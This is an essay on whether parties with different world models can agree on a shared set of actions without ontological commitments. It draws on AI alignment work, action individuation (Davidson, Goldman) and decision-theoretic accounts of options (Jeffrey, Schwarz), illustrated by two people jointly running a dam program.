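# Whether a shared action space avoids ontological commitments

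## What does it mean to agree on actions instead of outcomes?

When people decide something together, they usually compare the outcomes of each course of action and look for one that all of them can accept. This assumes that they describe outcomes in the same terms, which people who disagree about what the world contains may not do. For such cases, writers on planning, collective choice and artificial intelligence have worked out an alternative in which the group votes or bargains over actions. All the members seem to share these actions, even if no two of them conceive of the consequences in the same way. Whether they actually share them depends on what an action is and on how much of someone's view of the world is already built into its name.

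### World models and hidden variables

A world model is an agent's representation of what exists, how it changes, and what the agent's actions would cause. An agent can be a person, a committee or a machine. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by carrying "working models" of their surroundings, on which they can try out an action before taking it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, begins its history of the idea with Craik and reports that AI researchers do not agree on what a world model is. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, also finds the term ambiguous and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition covers a farmer's idea of how a valley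 drains as well as a robot's simulator.

Both works explain the idea using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step the world is in some state. The agent receives an observation, which depends on the state but may not reveal it, and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations.

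Much of the state consists of hidden variables, which are quantities that a model posits to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Most everyday objects are hidden in this sense, since the eye receives light and the mind infers trees and cars from it. A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and variables it contains. An ontological commitment is an assumption about what exists, or about how things fall into kinds, that a statement or procedure needs in order to have a definite meaning. For example, "The spring is running low" assumes that there is a spring.

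Suppose Ana and Ben jointly direct a program that controls a dam. Once an hour, the program reads a water gauge with 256 levels and sets the dam's gate to one of ten positions. Ana models the valley's water with a hidden spring whose pressure rises and falls, while Ben models it with soil that drains at an unseen rate. Neither model contains anything that corresponds to the hidden cause in the other.

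This can happen even if both of them are careful. Very different models of a river can match its record almost equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality. Knoben, Raman and colleagues (2024) compared 36 models across 559 American river basins in *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes*. The simplest model has one unseen store of water and one adjustable parameter, while the most elaborate have up to six stores and fifteen parameters. In most basins, between 2 and 28 of the models came within 0.05 of the best one on a standard score of fit, where 1 is a perfect match. Knoben and colleagues also cite a larger search by Spieler and Schütze, who tried about 7,500 model structures on twelve catchments. In each catchment, between 378 and 2,100 structures came within the same margin, with very different internal workings. The score summarizes years of errors in one number,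 so other measurements might still distinguish models that tie on it. The gauge record may well fit both Ana's and Ben's models, but a borehole might settle their disagreement.

There is a formal reason to doubt that a capable agent could enter an agreement without any world model, and so without an ontology. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and gives a method for extracting that model from the agent's policy. The proof assumes the agent fully observes the environment's state, so it leaves open which hidden variables, if any, such an agent would posit.

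### Why outcomes may be hard to compare

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that people care about much more than what they observe. If they cared only about what the gauge shows, different explanations of the same river would matter little. The essay imagines an AI system that tries to learn a person's preferences by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a mass killing is under way in a remote country, but the pictures happen not to show it, so the person ranks that world level with a peaceful one. When the pictures do show mass graves, usually through news reports, the person ranks the world low. The system may infer that the person prefers killings that stay out of the news, when the person wants the killing not to happen, whether or not anyone finds out.

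On this account, what people value is a function of the true values of hidden variables in their own world models, and those values may differ from anyone's estimates. But the variables may have no counterpart outside the model. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, which is more than wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could make that wish come true or fail. The pointers problem is to specify which variables in the environment, or in somebody else's model, correspond to the hidden variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means. There is hope for some variables, since Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a radically different world model could recognise the recurring pattern that people call a tree.

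Suppose Ana wants above all to keep the spring charged, and Ben wants to keep the soil from clogging. If each ranks the possible outcomes, Ana will rank them by spring pressure and Ben by drainage, and there may be no common list to vote on. They can still discuss flooded houses, which appear in both models. The problem is limited to things that one of them values under a description the other's model lacks.

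One response is to translate between models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats the same difficulty inside a single agent that replaces its world model. Suppose an agent is built to hold a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic, its goal is no longer defined. De Blanc looks for a map between the states of the two models. For every action, an agent that uses the map to cross to the other model, predicts the result there and crosses back should get nearly the same prediction as if it had not crossed. The two models' predictions about what the agent senses must also match under the map. In a small test, the agent first believes a corridor has four places and then learns that it has five. The best map from ten runs of a search program matched the two ends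 of the corridor and divided the new middle place about equally between the two old inner ones, so the goal of standing at the right-hand end survived.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it becomes unworkable for large models. The actions "left" and "right" stay the same in the old and new models, because de Blanc treats the agent's sets of motor and sensor symbols as fixed properties of its body and leaves aside models with different ones. The method relies on these unchanged actions to translate outcomes, which bears directly on Ana and Ben.

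### The proposal to choose among actions

If the parties already share a set of actions, they could skip the translation and choose among those actions. Wentworth considers a version of this as a fix for the picture-ranking scheme, in which the AI system tells the person what it could do and asks for a ranking of those actions. This makes the person an overseer, someone who approves, rejects or rates an AI system's actions. Wentworth gives three ways this could fail. The person may lack the capacity to work out the consequences, may have too inaccurate a model to get them right, or may have no place in the model for the action at all, as a premodern thinker might have had none for genetic engineering. However, Wentworth's own setup assumes a "full-blown Cartesian boundary", a fixed line between agent and world. The agent acts across that line through an output channel, the part of the world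 whose state counts as its action. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on, so it starts without such a channel.

The most exact statement of the proposal for several parties comes from Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*. Two principals, the people on whose behalf a machine will act, each describe its task by a POMDP of their own. Each has a private set of possible states, private beliefs about how states change and what observations they produce, and a private utility function, which assigns a number to every sequence of states. Three things are common to both descriptions: the set of actions, the set of observations and the number of steps. Critch and Russell call such descriptions compatible, because any policy for one is then also a policy for the other. Principal $j$ scores a policy $\pi$ by the sum

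$$\mathbb{E}^{j}[U^{j};\pi]=\sum_{\bar s}\mathbb{P}^{j}(\bar s;\pi)\,U^{j}(\bar s),$$

which takes every sequence of states $\bar s$ in that principal's own model, multiplies its utility by the probability that the principal gives it under the policy, and adds the products up. The states differ from one principal to the next, and $\pi$ stays the same. The principals then look for a Pareto-optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for one of them without making it worse for the other, each judging by their own sum.

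In their example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, so an even split gives each of them 20. If a robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this policy. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake would not follow it. That robot would give Alice the whole cake only if her share of the weight were at least two thirds, and Bob the whole cake only if her share were at most one third, so no fixed weight allows both. The policy amounts to a bet on the colour, which they can settle because both can see it.

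Ana and Ben could do the same. A policy that depends only on the latest gauge reading assigns one of ten positions to each of 256 levels. There are $10^{256}$ such policies, and they can write out any one of them without mentioning a spring or the soil. Ana scores a policy by what she expects it to do to the spring, Ben scores it by what he expects it to do to the soil, and they bargain over the scores.

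Part of the appeal is practical. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a longer early version of the same work, points out that parties who struggle to agree on how to share a machine will tend to get separate ones, which between states could mean an arms race. Planners dealing with climate change have reached a similar position. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper, advise groups to seek agreement "on actions, rather than on assumptions". In their example, four experts disagree about future rain and timber demand in a forested catchment, while a government chooses among three plans. Plan 1 does best if the future resembles the past, but falls 5 points short of the best plan if rain and timber demand both increase. Plans 2 and 3 never fall short by more than 1 point. The government can drop Plan 1 without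 deciding which expert is right. In law, Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how participants in disputes agree on the result of a case, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principle.

These cases differ in how much the parties share at the start. The four experts disagree about the amounts of things they all recognise, and net present value is the measure for every plan. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting rules such as approval voting to the choice of a policy for people who want different things but share one underlying decision process and its states. Ana and Ben disagree about which quantities exist, and only Critch and Russell's framework, with its private sets of states, allows for that.

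### What the parties would have to share

An action space is the set of alternatives from which an agent, or a group directing it, chooses. An option is one of those alternatives as somebody represents it in order to make a choice. Most of the formal work starts from a common action space. Critch and Russell build it into the definition of compatible problems, and de Blanc builds it into the agent's body. Zhu fixes the observation and action spaces "for simplicity" and adds that machines with different bodies would require another variable. But saying that Ana and Ben share an action space could mean at least five things.

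Ana and Ben might share labels. A label is the symbol for an option, apart from what anyone takes it to mean. Here, each label is a digit from 0 to 9 that the program can send to the gate's motor. They can check that they have the same ten digits the way they would compare two copies of a telephone number.

Ana and Ben might share the realisation of each label, which is the physical event that choosing the label causes. When the program sends a 4, current flows, a motor turns, the gate moves and the water level behind it begins to drop. If Ana counts the gate's new angle as what the program did, and Ben counts the flow of water past the gate, they assign different events to the same digit.

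A vote also needs a list of distinct candidates, so the parties have to agree on which options are the same. In Ana's model, the spring may compensate for any difference between positions 4 and 5, so she may count them as one option while Ben counts them as two.

A conditional plan is a policy with conditions, such as "if the river is in flood, close the gate". Ana and Ben can both read the number on the gauge, but to apply this plan they must also agree on when the river is in flood. Ana may look for a surge from the spring, while Ben may look for ground that can't absorb any more water.

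The predicted results come last. Each party has their own interpretation, which maps each label to the result it would have in each state of the world. The proposal is supposed to spare Ana and Ben from having to agree on these results, but if they back position 7 for contradictory reasons, their agreement is what philosophers and economists call spurious unanimity. Sharing the digits doesn't guarantee that they agree on the rest, so we have to ask separately whether a shared action space avoids ontological commitments in the labels, their realisation, the judgement of sameness, the application of conditions and the predicted results.

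The answer may also depend on whose ontologies the procedure must accommodate. A procedure has absolute neutrality if none of its assumptions conflicts with any possible world model, and relative neutrality if none conflicts with the models of the parties present. Ana's and Ben's models both contain a gate, ten positions for it and a clock that strikes the hours, so a ballot over gate positions may be neutral between them. An engineer who models the gate as creeping continuously under the weight of the water might deny that it has ten positions. That possibility counts against absolute neutrality, but it makes no difference to Ana and Ben unless the engineer joins them. Relative neutrality is enough for two people running a dam, but anyone drafting a voting rule for parties who have not yet joined would want something closer to absolute neutrality.

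## When do two descriptions name the same action?

One morning, the program sends a 7 to the gate's motor. The gate opens, water runs through, and by evening the meadow downstream is under water. Ben reports that the program set the gate to 7, released water and flooded the meadow. Ana may think he is wrong about the flood. If he gave three descriptions of one action, she can still talk about the same action as he does, but if he reported three separate actions, she can accept the first two and deny that the third took place.

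Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how to count actions in such cases. They mostly discuss people, and some reserve the word "action" for what someone does intentionally. But their ways of counting apply equally well to what a program does.

### One action under several descriptions

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump. The pump supplies a house with poisoned water that will kill the people inside. The man is moving his arm, pumping water and poisoning a household, and Anscombe asks whether there are as many actions as descriptions. She answers that there is one action, which he may intend under some descriptions and not others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, the pumping also scares a squirrel. "Scaring a squirrel" is then another description of the same action, though the man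 never meant to scare anything.

Donald Davidson defended the same thesis and supported it with an account of what action sentences mean. "Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom" implies "Donald buttered the toast". Davidson explained this by reading the longer sentence as a claim that there was an event, followed by a list of things true of it. Anyone who accepts the whole list must accept a shorter one. On this pattern, the sentence about the gate becomes

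$$\exists x\,\big(\text{Setting}(x)\land\text{By}(x,\text{program})\land\text{Of}(x,\text{gate})\land\text{To}(x,7)\land\text{At}(x,\text{6 a.m.})\big)$$

In words, there was an event $x$ that was a setting of the gate to 7 by the program at six. If $x$ also caused the meadow to flood, we can add that to the list of things true of $x$, but there is still only one action. Davidson concluded about people that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

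Anscombe thought it was plainly a mistake to count actions by counting descriptions. She compared it to thinking that the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* were two different men.

### A separate act for each property

Alvin Goldman rejected this view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) and returned to the subject in *Action and Crime* (1994), a reply to the legal philosopher Michael Moore. Goldman starts from the principle that if two things are one, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Suppose Ned plays the piano, which puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. If Ned's playing and his putting Dolly to sleep are the same act, then his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly. That seems false, because Dolly's falling asleep had nothing to do with Molly. Moore answers similar cases by saying that such sentences are true but odd because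 they repeat information, but Goldman points out that the sentence about Dolly and Molly repeats nothing.

The word "by" poses another problem for Davidson. Jasper checkmates his opponent by moving his queen, and gives the opponent a heart attack by checkmating. If giving the heart attack and moving the queen were the same act, he would also move the queen by checkmating, which gets the order backwards. Someone who thinks Jasper performs only one action can deny that "by" relates one act to another, since nobody says "by his checkmating". But they still have to explain the order, which everyone recognises, in some other way.

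Goldman holds that an act is an instance of exactly one property, which an agent has on a particular occasion. Playing the piano and waking Molly are different properties, so Ned performed at least two acts. They are connected by level generation, which is roughly the relation we express with "by" when we say that Ned woke Molly by playing the piano. Ned's moving his fingers generates his playing, and his playing generates both his putting Dolly to sleep and his waking Molly. Goldman draws this as a tree with the finger movements at the root. The lecture notes *Act individuation and basic acts* observe that this relation can't be causation, because flipping a switch doesn't cause the act of turning on the light.

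The obvious objection is that Goldman's view produces far too many acts. The man at the pump seems to perform one pumping, another pumping at noon and a third pumping while smiling. Goldman can answer that only one of these is an instance of the plain type "pumping", and that the others belong to narrower types. This answers the objection about counting, but Goldman also has to block a very natural inference, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. If the man's pumping occurred at noon, most people would conclude that his pumping and his pumping at noon were the same thing.

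### When did the killing happen?

Judith Jarvis Thomson made timing a central difficulty for the single-action view in 1971. In Bennett's version (*Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, 1973), A shoots B in a duel at dawn and B dies of the wound at dusk. If the shooting is the killing, then A's killing of B was over by noon, when B was still alive. But if the killing lasted until dusk, then A was still killing B all afternoon, even if B's bullet had killed A at dawn.

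Bennett's solution is that A performed one action, at dawn, and that it became a killing at dusk, when B died. An event can acquire a description after it is over. In 1813 a woman gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal*, but nobody could have truthfully described the birth that way until the opera existed. Bennett adds that prosecutors who have charged A with assault will change the charge to homicide when B dies, though A has done nothing further.

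This removes much of the difficulty for Davidson, but it doesn't refute Goldman, who can also date the killing to dawn and say it was simultaneous with the shooting but not identical to it. The law doesn't settle when a killing occurs either. Goldman reports that courts date it to the bodily movement when deciding whether the killer intended to kill at that time, but count from the death for the statute of limitations.

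Bennett's method is useful to Ana and Ben whichever view they take. He "splits" a description into what was true of the action when it happened and what became true of it later. This turns "The program flooded the meadow" into "at six, the program did something that later became a flooding of the meadow". Ana and Ben can then agree on what the program did at six, even if they still disagree about what became true of it later.

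### Whether there is a basic level

The splitting can go further. The gate takes a few seconds to reach 7, so one could say that the program did something that became "setting the gate to 7" only when the gate got there. Ana and Ben might hope that if they kept removing later effects, they would reach a description nobody could dispute.

Philosophers have looked for something similar, called basic actions, which an agent does without doing anything else as a means. The man poisons the household by pumping and pumps by moving his arm, but perhaps he doesn't move his arm by doing anything else. Arthur Danto argued that there must be basic actions, because otherwise an agent would always have to do something else first and could never begin.

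Philosophers have found it much harder to agree on which actions are basic. Many chose simple bodily movements, such as raising a finger. Jennifer Hornsby and others chose tryings, arguing that a person whose finger is suddenly paralysed can still try to move it. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, combines a mental act of trying with a physical act in which the brain activates nerves and muscles. On his account a worm, having no mind, has only the physical part. Someone who doubts that inner events of trying exist will not accept tryings as a neutral starting point, and someone without a theory of nerves can't agree to much about the neural event. Bodily movements are the most familiar of the three, but their defenders need to explain why movements are basic when trying seems to come first.

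The word "basic" also has several senses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a baseball pitcher may know how to throw only by throwing, and may be unable to move her hand in just that way without a ball. The pitch is then basic in terms of what she knows how to do, but not in terms of means and ends, because she still pitches by moving her hand.

Michael Thompson denies that there need be a basic level of means and ends. He argues that someone who intentionally pushes a stone from one point to another also intentionally pushes it half the way, a quarter of the way, and so on without end, and that each stretch is a further action by which they push it the full distance. Hornsby disputes this argument in *Basic Activity* and suggests that a notion of the basic can survive if it takes account of what agents know. In *Actions and Activity* (2012), Hornsby also holds that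 human action makes sense only through a category of process or activity, and that this is not a category of particular things. If that is right, even "the one thing that was done at six" assumes a disputed view of what sort of thing an action is.

For the dam, candidates for the basic action include sending the digit, running current through the motor and moving the gate. The concept of a basic action doesn't determine which one to choose, but Ana and Ben can use any of the three that both their models contain. This gives them relative neutrality, though a third party could still reject the level they chose.

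### What Ana and Ben agree on

Suppose Ben thinks the released water flooded the meadow because the soil could not drain, while Ana thinks a surge from the spring flooded it and would have done so whatever position the gate was in.

On Davidson's view, Ana and Ben are talking about one event. They agree that it was a setting of the gate to 7 and a release of water. Ben adds that it was a flooding of the meadow, and Ana rejects that description. She may add that it eased the pressure on the spring, which Ben will reject because he doesn't believe in the spring. They could disagree about almost everything else and still refer to the same event, as long as they could single it out, for example by the time, the place and the sound of the motor. This is the most favourable result for the claim that actions are common ground.

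Ana and Ben share less on Goldman's view. They agree that there was an act of setting the gate to 7, and that it generated an act of releasing water. Ben believes that the release generated a third act, flooding the meadow, and Ana believes that no such act occurred. Their disagreement about hydrology is therefore also a disagreement about which acts exist. Goldman suggests that when lawyers speak of a single act, they could mean either the act at the root of the tree or the whole tree. Ana and Ben agree about the root act but not about the whole tree.

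Goldman's and Davidson's views diverge widely when an engineer models the gate as creeping continuously and denies that it has ten positions. For Goldman, setting the gate to 7 is an instance of one particular property. An engineer who does not believe the gate can have that property must deny that the act took place, which leaves no root act. On Davidson's view, the engineer can point at the same event and call it a stretch of creep, provided the engineer's model contains an event with roughly those boundaries. If the model contains only a movement with no beginning at six, the two descriptions may not share an event even on Davidson's view.

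### Options that nobody has carried out

These arguments all concern events that have already happened. But when Ana and Ben vote, the gate hasn't moved, so they have no event to point at.

In *Dilemmas*, Ryle (1954) illustrates the difference with a city engineer who replaces a dangerous crossroads with a roundabout. The engineer can rightly claim to have prevented many accidents, but can't list them. The list can't include a collision at noon yesterday between this fire engine and that milk float, because no such collision took place and so there is none to refer to. Ryle concludes that predictions are also general. Before the Battle of Waterloo, a prophet could have predicted a battle there in any amount of detail, but any battle that fitted the description would have made the prediction correct. People could make statements about that particular battle only after it had happened.

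In *Time and Thisness*, Adams (1986) similarly argues that propositions about a particular person can't have existed before the person did, since otherwise they could have existed even if the person never had. Other philosophers doubt that talk about the future differs so much from talk about the past. *Discourse about the Future* (published online in 2010) traces the supposed restrictions to unease about events that are not yet bound to happen. Ryle himself breaks off, remarking that the subject stirs up "a nest of logical hornets".

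Ana and Ben can avoid most of that dispute. The ballot lists ten gate positions, and the program will send the digit for only one of them at the next hour. The other nine settings will never occur at that hour, so those nine options can't be events that the voters refer to, even if future events are as real as past ones and people can refer to them individually. An option has to be the same sort of thing whether it wins or loses, so all ten must be kinds of action.

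This matters because Davidson can treat several descriptions as naming one action only when there is a particular event for them to describe. The two sides agree about kinds of action. Goldman notes that his opponents accept that killing and curling one's finger are different types of act, even when a particular killing is a particular curling of a finger. So "set the gate to 7", "release water" and "flood the meadow" are three different options on either view, even though one view allows that a single action could carry out all three. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, finds a related distinction in Davidson's early work between an agent's general belief about a kind of action and the singular belief about the particular action. When they vote, Ana and Ben have only the general beliefs.

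To share a kind of action, Ana and Ben need to agree on what would count as an instance of it. Suppose the motor sticks and the gate stops slightly short of 7. Ana, who cares about the spring, may say that the program carried out the option they chose, while Ben, who has calculated the drainage for the full opening, may say that it did not. Afterwards they can point to what happened and argue about what to call it, but beforehand they have only the description, and each of them fills in what it leaves out from their own model. "Set the gate to 7" leaves out fairly little, but "Flood the meadow" leaves out so much that they can't even agree whether it belongs on the ballot, since Ben thinks the program could do it tonight and Ana thinks only the spring could.

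## Can an option be stated without assuming facts the chooser is unsure of?

A description longer than "set the gate to 7" would leave Ana and Ben less to fill in, but it could also include things neither of them knows. If the ballot read "set the gate to 7 with a sound motor", they would be comparing options on the assumption that the motor is sound. This problem arises even for someone choosing alone, because the value they calculate for an option depends on how they describe it.

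### Savage's functions and Jeffrey's propositions

In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the greatest expected utility. Critch and Russell's principals use the same kind of probability-weighted sum to score a policy. Decision theory has two main accounts of what an option is.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage treated an act as a function that gives an outcome for each state, where a state covers everything relevant outside the agent's control. For Ben, setting the gate to 7 might lead to a flooded meadow if the soil is clogged and a damp one if it isn't. For Ana, the outcome depends on the pressure in the spring. These are different functions, and Ben's model doesn't contain the states that Ana's function uses. Each party's interpretation of a label is a Savage act, so Ana and Ben couldn't put Savage acts on a common ballot until they agreed about the hidden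 variables.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay comparing the two accounts, points out that Savage's theory also requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes. These include absurd acts, such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. The agent also can't assign probabilities to their own acts, because acts and states belong to separate sets.

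The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected this separation in 1965. He treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, and an agent chooses an act by making a proposition true. The agent has a single stock of propositions, with a probability for each, and can leave out anything they consider impossible. "The gate will be at 7 at six o'clock" can belong to both Ana's stock and Ben's, so Jeffrey's options look much easier to share. But his account assumes that agents can describe their own acts as facts about the world, and such a description may imply other facts they are unsure of.

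### Too much detail and too little

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, starts from Jeffrey's account and asks which propositions should count as options. Suppose you find a shrub and consider eating one of its berries. It is in fact a blueberry, but for all you know it could be a poisonous tutsan berry. In one standard version of decision theory, the expected utility of an option $X$ is

$$EU(X)=\sum_{O}U(O)\,Cr(O\mid X),$$

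where $U(O)$ is the utility of outcome $O$, and $Cr(O\mid X)$ is your credence, or degree of belief, that $O$ will come about given that $X$ is true.

Suppose you are 80% sure that the berry is a tutsan berry. Let a blueberry be worth 10 to you, poisoning −100 and eating nothing 0. The expected utility of "eat a berry from the shrub" is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −78, so you should leave it alone. But the expected utility of "eat a blueberry" is 10, because a blueberry wouldn't poison you. If "eat a blueberry" were one of your options, maximizing expected utility would mean eating a berry you think is probably poisonous. The description is too specific because it assumes a fact you are unsure of. Schwarz shows that the same problem arises in causal decision theory, which uses your credence in each outcome on the supposition that you were to choose $X$.

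"Eat something" is not specific enough, because it leaves open whether you eat the berry or a cracker from your bag. Suppose the cracker is worth 2, and you are 99% sure that if you ate anything it would be the cracker. "Eat something" then has an expected value of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−78) = 1.2, which is better than eating nothing, even though eating the berry would be disastrous. That value depends on your prediction of what you would do, which is what the calculation was supposed to help you decide.

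Schwarz gives a stranger example, in which you get a reward if you close your eyes by accident and a punishment if you close them on purpose. You sensibly decide to keep them open. If they do close, it will most likely be by accident, so "close your eyes" has a high expected utility, even though you can't choose to close them by accident.

### Four conditions and a marksman

An agent can make a proposition true, in the sense Schwarz uses, if some available decision would bring it about. A decision is available if the agent would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. Four conditions then look reasonable:

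- Ability: a proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true.
- Cover: for anything the agent can make true, there is an option that would make it true if the agent chose it.
- Maximality: a proposition is an option only if no other option entails it.
- Deliberational Certainty: a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by making a decision.

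At a fork in a path, Ability rules out flying away, and Cover requires the list of options to include both turning left and turning right. Maximality removes "raise a hand" if the list contains "raise your left hand" and "raise your right hand". Deliberational Certainty excludes "eat a blueberry", because you can't learn what kind of berry it is by deciding to eat it.

A proposition isn't an option just because the agent is certain they can make it true. Suppose you know that one of two berries is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but you can't tell which is which. You can be certain that some available decision would lead to your eating the blueberry without knowing which decision that is. Deliberational Certainty excludes "eat the blueberry" as an option, but requiring only certainty that you can eat it does not.

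Some such condition on what the agent knows seems unavoidable. In 1981 David Lewis defined an agent's options as the most detailed propositions they can make true at will, provided these form a partition, meaning that in every possible case exactly one is true. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, objects that anyone who can raise a hand can also make it true that they raise a hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. The most detailed propositions would therefore specify every fact outside the agent's control.

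Schwarz concludes in *What are our options? (again)* that Lewis's definition often leaves an agent with no options. Suppose someone suspects, correctly, that a button is a light switch. They can make it true that they turn on the light by pressing the button, but this proposition entails that the button is a light switch. To form a partition, the options must also cover the possibility that the button is not a light switch, which the person can't make true. Schwarz had earlier proposed admitting an option only if the agent could make each uncertain thing it entails either true or false. But this still allows "press the button if and only if it is a light switch", which the person can make true without knowing how.

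The four conditions conflict in an example of Jeffrey's. An experienced marksman aims at a distant target and adjusts to the wind and the quality of the rifle. He has such fine control over his body that he is in effect choosing among thousands of combinations of force in his joints. Cover requires a different option for each combination. "I shoot at the target" is too general, because it fits thousands of them. A list of the forces would be specific enough, but the marksman doesn't know the forces, and deciding to shoot won't make him certain of them. So a description precise enough to satisfy Cover seems to violate Deliberational Certainty.

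One could object that the marksman chooses only to aim at the target, and that some unconscious process does the rest. Schwarz replies that the marksman has reasons for pointing the rifle in one direction rather than another, which come from his goals and his information. This is convincing for large differences in direction but less so for the smallest ones, and Schwarz grants that the marksman doesn't control every aspect of his movements. But the conflict arises even with only two options, such as turning left or right, because the chooser would still need to be certain of some fact about what they were doing. They could have misleading evidence against any such fact, and it is hard to see why making a decision should entitle them to ignore it.

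### Retreating to decisions and tryings

Most people are slightly unsure whether they can raise their arms, since their muscles might have just stopped working. If "raise my arms" were an option, it would probably have a higher expected utility than keeping them down, because people can raise their arms only if they aren't paralysed. But the wish not to be paralysed is no reason to raise one's arms. Jordan Howard Sobel and Paul Weirich therefore proposed that options are inner events, such as trying or deciding to raise one's arms. Weirich also noted that people sometimes have reasons to make a decision apart from the act it leads to, as when someone anxious about a choice decides in order to stop worrying.

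Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the most developed argument for this view. Jane comes to a raging creek that she can cross, though she seriously doubts it. Her double has the same beliefs and desires but can't cross. If crossing were an option for Jane and not for her double, they ought to do different things, though neither could tell which of the two she was. Hedden infers that people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He also requires that people be able to carry out their options and believe that they can. He argues that decisions meet all these requirements. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's view, for example, you can decide to do anything unless you believe that you would fail to do it if you decided to, so which decisions you can make depends only on your beliefs.

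Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that no account could meet these requirements. For any person, there could be someone else in exactly the same mental state who is about to be hit by an unseen bus. That second person will die before they can finish making any decision, so they have no options. If people in the same mental state must have the same options, then nobody has any. Koon keeps the requirement that people can carry out their options and gives up the idea that their mental states fix what the options are. Koon proposes that an option specifies a tiny movement for every muscle and mental faculty under the agent's conscious control. This gives the marksman enough options, but it builds a theory of muscles and mental faculties into each one.

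The marksman case is also a problem for Hedden. "He decides to shoot at the target" is no more specific than "he shoots at the target", and "he decides to hold the rifle at these exact angles" mentions angles he doesn't know. Schwarz adds that people can be wrong about what they have decided and about whether they can decide it.

Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, defend options as tryings instead. They argue that anyone who tries to try to do something is already trying to do it, so nobody can attempt a trying and fail. This supports the idea that a person's options should be things they can't fail at. Their discussion of options in decision theory cites Schwarz among related work, but it doesn't argue against Schwarz's proposal or explain how the marksman could tell thousands of tryings apart.

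For Ana and Ben, rephrasing the option as "try to recharge the spring" removes only the assumption that the program will succeed. Holguín and Lederman think people can try to do things they believe impossible, such as lifting a rock with their minds, so Ben might even be able to try it. But he would still have to borrow the spring from Ana's model to say what he was trying to do.

### Options as probabilities

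Jeffrey had a second account of options, which Schwarz describes as largely forgotten. It represents a choice by the probabilities the agent gives to various propositions when making it. The agent doesn't have to be certain of anything they are about to do. Someone who decides to eat the berry might give some probability to eating a blueberry, some to eating a tutsan berry, and a little to being unable to move.

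The difficulty is where the probabilities come from. Schwarz imagines a robot that can send its motors a command that normally moves it left. A glass wall or a slippery floor might prevent this, so its option might be to move left with probability 0.8 and stay in place with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is more likely to be slippery than it thought, the option might change to 0.5 and 0.5. One could program the robot with the rule

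$$P(\text{left})=Cr(\text{no wall, not slippery})+0.5\times Cr(\text{no wall, slippery}).$$

If the robot is sure there is no wall and 40% sure that the floor is slippery, the rule gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If it then becomes certain that the floor is slippery, the rule gives 0.5. But with a fixed rule, the robot could never learn that the command also fails on carpet. To learn this, it needs to represent the command separately from its effects, so that it can revise its beliefs about what the command does.

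This account wouldn't give Ana and Ben common options either. Ana would represent setting the gate to 7 by probabilities for different pressures in the spring, and Ben by probabilities for different drainage rates.

### Labels that describe nothing

Schwarz solves this by giving the robot new propositions that describe nothing. The command $L$ that normally moves the robot left is an electrical signal, so the robot can't believe or disbelieve it. Schwarz therefore adds a new element $L^*$ to the propositions to which the robot assigns probabilities. $L^*$ doesn't mean that the robot moves left, or that current flows through a wire. When the robot chooses $L^*$, it becomes certain of $L^*$, and its wiring produces $L$.

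The general theory replaces motor commands with control states, the internal states through which an agent's beliefs and desires direct its behaviour. Each control state $X$ has its own primitive option proposition $X^*$. No ordinary proposition entails $X^*$ or follows from it. $X^*$ represents $X$ only in that a reliable mechanism brings about $X$ whenever the agent chooses $X^*$.

Primitive propositions resolve the conflict between the conditions. The marksman can have as many of them as he has control states, which satisfies Cover, and he doesn't have to know what any of them does to his joints. Maximality holds because no primitive proposition entails another. Becoming certain of one doesn't rule out any way the world might be, so he doesn't need evidence for it.

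The ability requirement is harder to satisfy. A demon might be watching you, ready to strike you down as soon as you are about to decide to turn left. You would still have an $X^*$ for turning left, but you couldn't choose it. Schwarz excludes such cases by restricting decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. The theorist is then making an assumption about the world, which the agent doesn't have to share.

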